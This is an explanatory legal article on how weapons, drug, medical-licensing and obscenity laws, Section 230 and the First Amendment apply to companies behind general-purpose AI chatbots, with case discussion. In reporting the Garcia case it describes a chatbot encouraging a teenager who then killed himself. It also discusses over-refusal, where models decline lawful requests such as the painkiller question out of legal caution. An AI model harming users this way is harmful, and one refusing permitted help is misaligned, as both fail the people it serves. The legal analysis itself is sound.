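# How laws on weapons, drugs, medical advice and obscenity apply to general-purpose AI models

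## Laws about particular subjects, and models that answer questions on all of them

A content-specific law regulates speech, images or information on one subject, and most legal systems have many such laws. Explosives laws restrict sharing bomb-making instructions, drug laws forbid advertising illegal sales, medical licensing laws let only qualified people diagnose and prescribe, and obscenity laws ban some sexual material. Legislators wrote these laws with publishers, dealers, exporters and doctors in mind.

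A general-purpose AI model responds to users on nearly any subject, and its maker did not build it for one regulated activity. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. Such a model's output, which may be text, images or other material, can fall under explosives law in one response and medical licensing law in the next. Whether those laws apply to the company that made the model is mostly unsettled, and the answer varies with how each law is written.

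### The parts of a content-specific law

The US federal law on bomb-making instructions is a short example of a content-specific law. Section 842(p) of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the main collection of federal crimes, forbids anyone to teach or demonstrate the making or use of an explosive, or to distribute information about it, if the speaker intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence or gives it to a particular person knowing that this person intends such a use. *Bomb-Making Online*, a Congressional Research Service legal briefing for members of Congress, lists the elements of the offence, each of which a prosecutor has to prove. Other content-specific laws can be broken down in much the same way, into a regulated person, a forbidden act, a kind of content, a mental-state requirement and some exceptions.

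Section 842(p) applies to "any person", including companies. Section 2052 of the California Business and Professions Code, a medical licensing law, also applies to any person, but it covers treating the sick, or advertising that one does, without a valid certificate, so in effect it regulates everybody except certificate holders. A model is not a person in law, so both laws can apply only to somebody behind the model.

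These laws prohibit particular acts, some of which describe running a chatbot more clearly than others. A company that runs a chatbot is clearly distributing something. It is much less clear whether the company also "teaches", "diagnoses" or "prescribes", and whether it acts when it releases the model or each time the model answers.

These laws can cover a very broad range of content. Section 842(p) covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part," the manufacture or use of explosives, which on its face includes a school chemistry book. The book is legal because of the mental-state requirement, the part of an offence that requires the defendant to have known, intended or recklessly disregarded something. A teacher who explains why some fertilisers explode does not intend a bomb to go off, and does not know of any pupil who is planning to set one off.

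Other laws have express exceptions that protect the teacher. US export rules control sending certain technical information abroad, but the version in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, exempts anything already published, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exemption also covers work that an author sends to a journal, or to researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of publishing it. However, a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm frame remains controlled even if someone posts it online.

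The four main families of content-specific law lean on different parts of this structure.

| Family | What usually decides the case | Typical mental state | Typical exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The speaker's purpose, or an export | Intent or knowledge about a violent crime | Already published (export rules) |
| Drugs | Helping a drug felony, or advertising a sale | Knowledge or intent | Advocacy, and price information without an attempted deal |
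| Medical advice | Whether the speaker has a licence | Often none in the text | Emergencies, family remedies |
| Obscenity and sexual images | The material itself | Knowledge of what the material is | Serious artistic or scientific value (obscenity) |

The drug row comes from section 843 of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to use any "communication facility", meaning the post, telephone, radio or any other means of communication, to help bring about a drug felony. Each use is a separate offence. A neighbouring provision bans online advertisements for illegal drug sales, but not material that merely advocates using a drug or gives prices without trying to arrange a deal. The advertising ban may therefore cover a link to a dealer, but it does not cover an essay in favour of legalising heroin.

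Context matters least for sexual images. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists, among the rules that chatbot operators face, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A user's good purpose does little to excuse such an image. A developer's defence also depends on the subject. It can answer a weapons or drugs charge by pointing to what it did not know, but ignorance is a weaker answer to a charge of practising medicine without a licence, since the California section contains no express requirement of knowledge.

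### One question, five people who might answer it

Suppose someone asks whether it is dangerous to drink alcohol while taking acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. The information is public. The US drug regulator, the FDA, made an alcohol warning part of a new liver warning on acetaminophen packets, and part of a stomach-bleeding warning for drugs such as aspirin and ibuprofen. People who give the same correct answer can be in different legal positions, depending on who they are.

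A licensed pharmacist has a duty to counsel patients and can breach it by staying silent. Federal rules in the eCFR for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, require states to set standards for pharmacists' counselling. These must cover common severe side effects and interactions that the pharmacist judges significant. Congress imposed the duty in 1990, and the federal health department, HHS, later found that nearly all states had extended it to every patient. HHS also found that pharmacists often failed to warn undercover "shoppers" about dangerous drug interactions.

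A friend has no such duty. California's licensing law does not exempt advice just because it is unpaid, but telling someone to skip the wine falls well short of diagnosing or treating an illness. Section 2058 of the California Business and Professions Code exempts help in an emergency and "the domestic administration of family remedies", and section 2727 (2019), in the nursing chapter, exempts free nursing by friends and relatives.

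A reader who follows a mistaken answer in a book will usually get no compensation from the publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which concerned a mushroom guide, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of what they print. If the answer is on a web forum, the person who posted it is responsible for it, but is often anonymous and hard to find. The forum itself can rely on Section 230, the 1996 US statute under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information supplied by someone else.

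A chatbot fits none of these positions. It has no licence that could be revoked, it can't be excused as a friend giving advice, and its answers aren't written by an outside author or forum member. If the user asks only the general question, the answer resembles a line in a reference book. But she may go on to say that she has taken eight tablets since the morning, drinks every evening and has a pain in her side, and then ask whether she can take two more. A reply to that is close to what the pharmacist does at the counter, and perhaps close to diagnosis. The same model wrote both answers, and nobody at the company noticed the conversation moving from one legal category towards another.

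### Who can answer for an output

In the simplest case, three parties are involved in an output. The developer trained the model, the deployer offers it to the public in a product, and the user typed the question. The deployer may be the same company as the developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, or a different one, such as a pharmacy chain that builds a help desk on another company's model. The user may have tricked the model into an answer that the developer and deployer had tried to prevent.

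*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that AI providers' terms of service make users responsible for outputs, including their legality. Such a contract can settle responsibility between the company and the user, but it does not bind prosecutors or third parties harmed by the output.

Liability is harder to divide between a model's developer and its deployer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ordinary rule of product liability, the law that makes a maker answer for harm from a defective product. Everyone in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court lets them sort out who finally pays. The supplier of a component, however, is liable only if the component was itself defective, if the integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in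 the integration. This exception assumes that one can still tell the component from the finished product. When a deployer fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the model further for its own purpose, the two merge, and a court would have to work out which change caused which behaviour. The European Union's AI Act addresses part of the problem by giving a deployer that substantially modifies a system the legal duties of its provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, which makes it difficult to trace a harm to a design choice.

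Individuals can face criminal liability too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law on sexual images of children that users generate, warns project managers, programmers who publish open-source software and researchers who release models of this risk.

Nobody can collect damages from an AI model, but in the experiments of *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), about a third of mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one scenario. Part of that blame then shifted to the user or the victim. Users usually have less money than the companies, so a victim could win a lawsuit and still not be fully compensated.

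### Three routes to court

Most weapons, drugs and obscenity laws are designed to be enforced by criminal prosecution. The state must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's mental state. Prison is possible, with a maximum of four years for a first offence under the drug communication rules and eight for a repeat offender. A company cannot go to prison, but courts can fine it and prosecutors can charge its staff individually.

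Regulators and attorneys general can also bring civil cases. Under the same drug statute, the federal attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without a criminal conviction. State attorneys general have brought the most such civil cases against AI companies. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June. California followed in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

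The October complaints include allegations of dangerous medical advice and help with violence, which are subjects covered by content-specific laws. But their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. This approach is appealing because a state that sues over deception has to prove what the company told the public, without having to show that a chatbot practised medicine or that anyone at OpenAI knew of a user's violent plans.

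The third route is the private suit. Criminal statutes do not usually give injured people a private right of action (a right to sue under the statute itself), so private plaintiffs mostly rely on general law. According to Baker McKenzie, plaintiffs in cases over chatbots and self-harm usually combine claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Four individuals filed suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on the day the eight states sued.

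In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson expected liability for developers and deployers to be difficult to establish because of free-speech protection, statutory requirements such as knowledge and, in some cases, Section 230. He may still be right that plaintiffs will struggle to win. So far these obstacles have not stopped plaintiffs from suing, though they may have influenced which claims plaintiffs bring.

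### Why it matters that the model is general

Most of the difficulty in applying these laws comes from the models' generality. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but a model's developer never sees most of the model's answers. The developer trains the model to predict missing words across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it with further training. In doing so, it chooses which kinds of request the model should decline, how cautious it should be about medicines, and when it should mention a doctor. Traditional publishing law gives little guidance on a speaker who sets policy for millions of answers without approving any of them.

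The developer also cannot list the questions in advance. Wang and colleagues stress that foreseeability is a basic limit on legal liability, and that courts have been reluctant to hold the makers of general tools responsible for what people do with them. Nobody sues a telephone maker over a crime planned by phone. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI companies, since a model, unlike a telephone, composes its own words. Foreseeability also depends heavily on how specifically the harm is described. No developer could foresee the woman with the eight tablets, but any developer could foresee that thousands of people would ask about painkillers and alcohol, and could test for it. Wang and colleagues do not think generality should excuse developers, who are few and powerful and keep control over the core of the system.

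A pharmacist in Ohio works under Ohio's rules, but a single AI model serves users in all fifty states and most of the world's countries, where laws can differ even on the same subject. California and New York both regulate "companion" chatbots, but Baker McKenzie reads New York's definition as narrower because it depends on particular design features, such as asking unprompted emotional questions. California's law could therefore cover a product that New York's does not.

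### Three possible results

A company can respond to these laws by having its model decline requests. Over-refusal means declining, or answering uselessly, a request that was lawful and reasonable to answer. The painkiller question shows why a company might come to over-refuse. A pharmacist who says nothing may breach a duty, but a developer whose model replies only "please consult a professional" breaches none of the laws described above. Such refusals are fairly easy to find but harder to attribute to legal risk, because fear of bad publicity or clumsy training would produce the same refusals.

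A company can also geofence a model, which means changing or withholding a function according to the user's location. If it does, the same question should get different answers in different jurisdictions, and those differences should match differences in the law, not just in the language of the question.

The remaining possibility is that the rules themselves change. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive already treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants legislation imposing heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. New liability could in turn affect the other two results, because it would increase the penalties for harmful answers but not for refusals, unless legislators also account for the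 harm that refusals cause.

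## Whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for what its model writes

If Section 230 covered the text that chatbots write, most private lawsuits and state-law claims against AI companies would fail early, usually before a court considered what the company knew or whether it needed a licence. By December 2026 no appeal court had decided whether it does. The few relevant trial-court rulings suggest that the statute protects a company whose software passes on somebody else's words, but probably not one whose model composes the words.

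### What the statute requires

The core sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). A company is protected only if it satisfies every part of that sentence.

A hosted chatbot easily counts as an interactive computer service, roughly any system that lets many users reach a server. The definition also covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and AI companies can fairly say that this describes a chatbot summarising a web page. But the definition only determines who may claim protection, and meeting it does not make the summary somebody else's information.

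Section 230 also applies only if the lawsuit treats the company as a publisher or speaker. Defamation is the standard example, since it makes people liable for publishing a false statement. A claim that a company misled customers about its own product is different, because the company made those statements itself. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on claims of that kind, so Section 230 should matter little to their central charge.

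Most of the disagreement about AI concerns the word "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, a company can lose its protection for a post it co-wrote with a user.

Some laws apply whether or not a company meets these conditions. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, including the statutes on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, which Congress expressly named. It therefore doesn't stop federal prosecutors from using the bomb-making and drug statutes. Private plaintiffs usually can't use this exception. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit refused to apply it to a suit that victims of Hamas attacks had brought under the civil part of an antiterrorism law. Section 230 doesn't limit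 intellectual property law either, although appeals courts disagree on whether that includes state laws against exploiting a person's likeness. Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking claims in 2018.

Section 230 has no general exception for state law, so states may enforce their own laws only where these are consistent with it. This limits how they can enforce medical licensing rules, criminal drug laws and product liability law. An AI company would therefore benefit most from Section 230 in state-law cases.

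### Who contributed the unlawful part

Courts treat a company as having helped to create content if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Displaying, shortening or tidying a post is not enough. The Ninth Circuit developed this test in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say whom they would live with. Those questions were allegedly discriminatory in themselves, so Section 230 did not protect the site for them or for the profiles it built from the answers. It did protect the site for what subscribers wrote in an open comment box.

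The judges added an example that fits AI models well. An editor who removes "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork makes an innocent message defamatory and is responsible for the result.

### Four kinds of output

Suppose a pharmacist sues because an online product has falsely linked her to illegal opioid sales.

The easiest case is a search snippet that copies two sentences from an inaccurate newspaper article about the pharmacist. The newspaper made the accusation and the search engine displayed it, so the pharmacist can sue the newspaper. Google even won *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), where its own trimming caused the problem. A snippet had run together parts of two neighbouring court listings, which put a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child". The Sixth Circuit did not regard this automated editing as a material contribution. A chatbot that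 searches the web and quotes a page word for word is in much the same position as the search engine.

A summary of several sites is harder to classify. One site may report that police questioned the pharmacist about missing opioids, and another that a different pharmacist in the same town was convicted. If the model merges the reports and says she was convicted, it has added the falsehood, like the editor who removed "not". If it only rephrases a false accusation from one of the sites, the company still has a reasonable argument for protection, because the unlawful part came from the site. A court might therefore have to compare the summary with its sources before deciding whether Section 230 applies.

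Some recent sources suggest that Section 230 may not protect a company even when its model only summarises other people's content. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was itself the content provider of the dossiers on individuals that it compiled for sale. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns platforms in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that an AI summary of user reviews may count as new content.

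Section 230 probably does not protect a company from liability for text that its model composes without quoting or summarising anybody. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, decided in March 2026. Scammers had advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram to push up the price of a Chinese penny stock. Their victims alleged that Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, had used AI to generate some of the false text and images. As Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the judge accepted that the tool would not have produced this wording without the scammers' input. He still treated the wording as Meta's creation and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

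On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs were victims of a similar scheme but complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Section 230 protected Meta in that case because the scammers alone had written the unlawful content. If Meta can be responsible for AI text that a scammer requested, a chatbot company will find it difficult to deny responsibility when its model makes an accusation that no user requested.

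*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law bars certain state-law claims about false statements that led people to buy shares. The argument that got the plaintiffs past Section 230, that Meta helped to make such statements, also brought their claims under that bar. Goldman points out that plaintiffs often get past Section 230 but then lose on other grounds.

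A reply from a user-designed character is the hardest case because another person supplied part of the material. On Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI personas, a user can create a character by entering a name, a description and a definition, and can then share it. The company looks much like a host if the creator writes the accusation against the pharmacist into the description and the character repeats it, but it looks like the author if the creator writes only "a gossipy neighbour" and the model invents the accusation.

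Many characters will fall between these extremes. A creator might ask for a neighbour who accuses everybody of dealing drugs, and the model might then write an accusation against the pharmacist. Under Seeborg's reasoning, the company would still be partly responsible because the creator only provided the inspiration. Another judge could reasonably disagree if the creator's instructions left the model little choice. The outcome may depend on technical evidence about how much of the reply came from the creator's description and how much from the company's training.

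### The arguments over protection

The argument against protection starts from the statute's text. A model generates the words of its replies, so the company that built it is at least partly responsible for creating them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, took this view in 2023. He told the *Washington Post*, in remarks quoted by Brown, that when someone challenges content created by ChatGPT as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Cox's opinion, given decades after the law passed, does not bind any court, but it matches the statute's wording.

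Brown also reports a more practical objection from the law professor Eugene Volokh, that immunity would leave a defamed person with nobody to sue. Section 230 usually protects the host of a statement but lets the defamed person sue its author. That person would lose this remedy if a chatbot company could name its model or the training data as the author.

The law professor Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu argued in *Authorbots* (2023) that Section 230 would probably protect providers of services such as ChatGPT in many cases, and that users faced more legal risk than people assumed. Supporters of protection can also point out that a model writes nothing until somebody prompts it. This argument works well when the prompt contains the unlawful material, for instance when a user asks for a translation of a defamatory letter. But if a user says she has taken eight painkillers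 and asks whether she can take two more, the argument is weak, because a dangerous "yes" would come from the model even though she supplied the facts.

The law professor Jess Miers told Brown that it is hard to justify holding a company liable for illegal output if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvented them. Miers nevertheless thinks that AI companies generally fall outside Section 230, because their systems reflect the companies' own editorial choices, and she favours a new immunity designed for generative AI. Her point about safeguards concerns fault, and courts can consider it when they decide whether a company was careless.

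AI companies may also argue that their models only remix other people's text from their training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail whenever the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's observation that people, too, speak by rearranging words and phrases they have come across. A columnist who does this is still considered the author of her articles.

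A better objection is that denying protection could greatly increase liability for offering a writing tool. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter compare two kinds of federal false-advertising claim against a platform. A plaintiff who accuses the platform of helping an advertiser has to prove that it knew about the false advertising. After *Bouck*, a plaintiff who calls the platform the ad's creator might only have to show that it provided the AI tool. Judges could limit this increase in liability by reading the advertising law more narrowly.

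### What the courts have done since 2023

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley were more cautious than Cox. They thought companies could keep a plausible Section 230 argument by building systems that piece together third-party text, as search snippets do. The argument would weaken the more a company trained a model to follow the company's preferences, so the law might reward companies that did less safety work.

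Their point about snippets has held up well. The worry about safety training has not come true so far, since Seeborg relied on Meta's tool having generated the wording and did not ask how closely Meta had shaped the tool's preferences. If composing the text is enough to lose protection, a company gains nothing under Section 230 by leaving its model without safety training. Stanford HAI also noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested in *Gonzalez v. Google* that generative AI would fall outside the statute. He said this at oral argument, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

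Defendants in the best-known chatbot cases have mostly relied on defences other than Section 230. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, in 2025 under ordinary fault rules. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge let the case proceed in July 2026 and said that its early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

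*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is not a precedent on Section 230 in either direction, though people often misread it. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to its characters, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Her 49-page order does not mention Section 230, because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and on the argument that the app was not a product. The order does include an allegation relevant to Section 230, that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway had to accept it as true at that stage. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) took the company's silence on Section 230 as a sign that it doubted the defence.

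In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. OpenAI did so the following month in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described Section 230's application to AI tools that transform or summarise content as a question of first impression, meaning that courts had yet to decide it.

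Appeal courts may take a long time to decide whether Section 230 covers what a model writes. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cases may also settle before anyone can appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits first. The ruling makes even a good Section 230 argument much less valuable to AI companies in the western states, because the savings come from early dismissal.

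### Recommendations, design and the company's own speech

Social-media cases offer plaintiffs two other ways around Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's "For You Page" had recommended a video of the challenge to the girl. Although other people had made the video, the Third Circuit held that TikTok's selection of videos for her was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it.

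If choosing other people's videos counts as a company's own expression, composing a reply surely does too. A New York appeals court rejected that premise in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) and, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes, warned of almost unlimited liability for third-party content. But a judge could agree entirely with *Patterson* and still hold that a chatbot's reply is not third-party content.

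Other plaintiffs challenge a product's design instead of anything it published. The Ninth Circuit allowed this in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles case about social-media addiction, Judge Carolyn Kuhl similarly left publication decisions protected but let the plaintiff challenge beauty filters, features that maximise engagement and failures to verify age, according to Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). The jury found against Meta and Google. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff had been addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms.

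A chatbot company would struggle to make Meta's argument, because the model writes most of what its users read. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases can still base claims on the product's design, in case a court decides that the replies are somebody else's information. In *Garcia*, for example, the plaintiff complained about missing age checks and characters programmed to stutter and claim to be human.

*Anderson* also makes it harder for an AI company to argue both that a model's output is the company's own protected speech and that it came from "another" content provider. The company can plead the two defences in the alternative, or rely, as Character.AI did, on its users' right to receive the speech.

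## Whether the First Amendment protects a model's output

A company that can't use Section 230, because its own model composed the words, may still argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them. The First Amendment reaches further than Section 230, because it limits federal criminal law and can also stop a court from awarding damages in a private lawsuit. Courts have not settled whether it covers what a chatbot writes. The federal judge who faced the question most directly, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, left it open.

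### The two questions a court asks

A court first asks whether the output is speech. Words written by people easily qualify. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) lists recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices among the mundane things that the law already treats as speech, and the Second Circuit treated computer code as speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. If a court decides that a model's output is not speech, a state can regulate it much like any other product and needs only a reasonable justification.

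If the output is speech, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on chatbots explaining how poisons work would be content-based, but a rule requiring chatbot companies to encrypt users' conversations would not be.

Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive law would work. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) notes that few laws survive this test. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, a milder test under which a law must not burden much more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and upheld the law that banned TikTok unless its US business left Chinese control, because the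 government had an interest in keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary.

A law restricting speech can survive strict scrutiny, as when Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing intimate images without consent in *State v. Casillas* (2020). According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the court stressed that the ban covered only intentional, non-consensual sharing of private material and exempted protected speech such as journalism.

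A state can also punish a few unprotected categories of speech for their content without having to satisfy strict scrutiny. If a chemistry student asks a chatbot how cyanide kills, and the model explains that it stops the body's cells from using oxygen, that answer falls into none of these categories, although other conversations about cyanide could.

| Category | What it covers | A cyanide conversation that might qualify |
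|---|---|---|
| Incitement (*Brandenburg v. Ohio*, 1969) | Speech meant to produce imminent lawless action, and likely to | Urging an angry user to poison somebody tonight |
| True threats | Serious expressions of intent to commit violence | A message telling a named person that she will be poisoned |
| Defamation | False, damaging statements of fact about a person, made with the required fault | A false report that a named pharmacist poisoned a patient |
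| Obscenity | Sexual material that fails the Supreme Court's *Miller* test | None |
| Speech integral to crime | Words that form part of committing an offence | Helping a user who has said whom he plans to poison |

Falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection, so a wrong answer about cyanide can still be protected speech. Courts have addressed advice from licensed professionals in a separate line of cases, including *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court case about talk therapy.

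### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. His parents noticed that he was withdrawing, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys Targaryen chatbot that he could come home to her right then. The chatbot encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

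Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the conversations were speech that users had a right to receive. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a long line of precedents for this argument, in which courts threw out negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech. Some of those cases involved a minor's suicide.

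Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 first considered whether Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, since people in court can usually assert only their own. She decided that it could. The Supreme Court had allowed a beer seller to challenge an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer, and Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit would restrict what it could distribute to its users. She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights, citing a 1983 ruling about a talking cat.

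The second step was to decide whether the users were receiving speech. The defendants had compared the characters with video-game characters and with social media, both of which the Supreme Court had protected. Conway asked how the chatbot resembled them. The Court had protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots). She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

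Conway only refused to end the case before anyone had produced evidence, so Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project overstate the order when they describe it as a ruling that the outputs are not protected speech. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman supposed that the defence would take the phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again at summary judgment, when a judge rules on the evidence without a trial.

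The reasoning is also not very convincing, because Conway relied on a Supreme Court opinion about software that removes posts. Deleting a post may not express anyone's view, but a character's reply consists of sentences, and Garcia's case depended on her son having understood them.

The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal, objecting in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the order presumed the output was not expressive. But a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that point, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges may find the order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

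### The argument from the reader's rights

People who argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output mostly rely on the rights of the people who read it. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made this argument in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), and Volokh applied it to lawsuits against AI companies in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024).

The argument that the First Amendment protects a model's output because people have a right to receive it rests on two Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), it struck down a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs, largely because customers had a strong interest in knowing them. *Lamont* is the more useful case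 for AI companies. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, points out that the senders were foreign governments whose rights were doubtful, so the addressees won on the basis of their own rights. Volokh similarly argues that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he is dead and has no constitutional rights.

Under this theory, the student who asked about cyanide has a strong claim even though no person wrote the chatbot's explanation. She wanted the explanation, understood it and may use it in an exam. If a textbook contained the same sentence, the government could not ban the book without satisfying strict scrutiny.

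Volokh also argues that users have a right to use models as tools for their own speech, as they use cameras. That would help the student if she put the explanation in an essay. He thinks companies have speech rights too, because they choose training data and adjust their models much as a publisher sets a newspaper's editorial line. This claim is weaker for the cyanide answer because no one at the company chose that sentence, though somebody probably decided that the model should explain toxicology and refuse to help poisoners.

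Lyons goes further and says that courts have never required a human author. He relies on *Brown*, where the Court protected games in which players interact with computer-controlled characters. But a writer scripted most of those characters' lines, so *Brown* does not settle whether the First Amendment protects lines that nobody wrote.

The argument from readers' rights has a similar gap, since the speakers in both *Lamont* and *Virginia Pharmacy* were human. It may also protect too much. A blood-sugar monitor gives its owner information she wants to read, but few judges would apply strict scrutiny to a rule about its accuracy. Dobson Santiago takes this danger seriously, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of data on doctors' prescribing as speech and struck down a state privacy law. He would protect output that communicates ideas or information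 to people and leave a system's functional design open to regulation. That would probably protect the cyanide answer but not the monitor's sensor, and the number on the monitor's screen would still be a hard case.

### The argument from the missing speaker

Opponents of protection usually start with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. The majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a collection of its own, but expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

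Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about AI. She asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts are hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt because even researchers do not fully understand why models decide as they do. Four of the nine justices have therefore questioned whether an AI's moderation decisions count as expression, but none of them answered the question.

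Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that a chatbot's answer is nobody's communication, because the model has no rights, the company did not mean to say it and the user was only asking. In a passage Volokh quotes, Salib writes that AI companies "are not trying to create a system with outputs that communicate their own message". They want a system that can produce nearly any message.

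Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it. Under this rule, a machine-learning system's output is not its programmers' speech, because they can't know the output in advance.

Under Austin and Levy's rule, the cyanide answer is not the company's speech, because nobody there knew what the model would write. Salib would agree, because the company has no message about cyanide. Barrett's question could be answered either way. If the company had trained the model to follow a written policy on poisons, the model's answer would partly carry out a human choice, and a court could see the model as a tool for applying that policy.

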